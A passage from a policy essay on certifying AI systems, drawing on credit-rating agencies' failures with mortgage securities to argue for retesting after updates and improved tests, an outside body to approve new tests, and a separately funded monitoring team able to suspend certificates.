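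Frequent re-testing costs money and can interrupt services that people rely on. A certifier could limit the cost and disruption by running a short set of tests after minor updates and a full assessment after major ones. But someone has to decide which updates are minor, and the developer would benefit from having an update classed that way. There is direct evidence that AI systems change quickly, but none on how long a certificate should last.

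When a certifier develops a better test, it should retest every system it has already certified. S&P failed to do this with its stricter mortgage model in 2006. Retesting would often be cheaper for AI systems than for mortgage securities. For example, 100 runs on each of ten certified models would cost $50,000 at $50 a run, roughly the lowest reported cost of an attack on the UK institute's Zero Energy network.

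This duty could discourage a certifier from improving its tests, since a new test might show that its old certificates were wrong. Indecision about existing deals helped delay S&P's new CDO model. An outside body should therefore decide when a new test is ready. That body could also give developers a short period to fix a problem, with limits on risky uses in the meantime, so the certifier does not have to choose between ignoring a failure and withdrawing the whole certificate at once.

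The rating agencies neglected monitoring in favour of new deals, so a certifier should have a separate monitoring team, with money that the certifier cannot spend on new business. The developer could pay for the whole monitoring period in advance, into an account that a third party controls.

At one agency that rated CDOs, the surveillance department was less generous than the ratings department, which gives some direct support to the argument for separate judgment. The monitoring team also needs authority to suspend a certificate, so that it can act on its doubts. Separate monitoring would require the certifier to employ more people and repeat some of its own work. Suspension would also do little about a model that anyone can download, because the developer cannot recall the copies.
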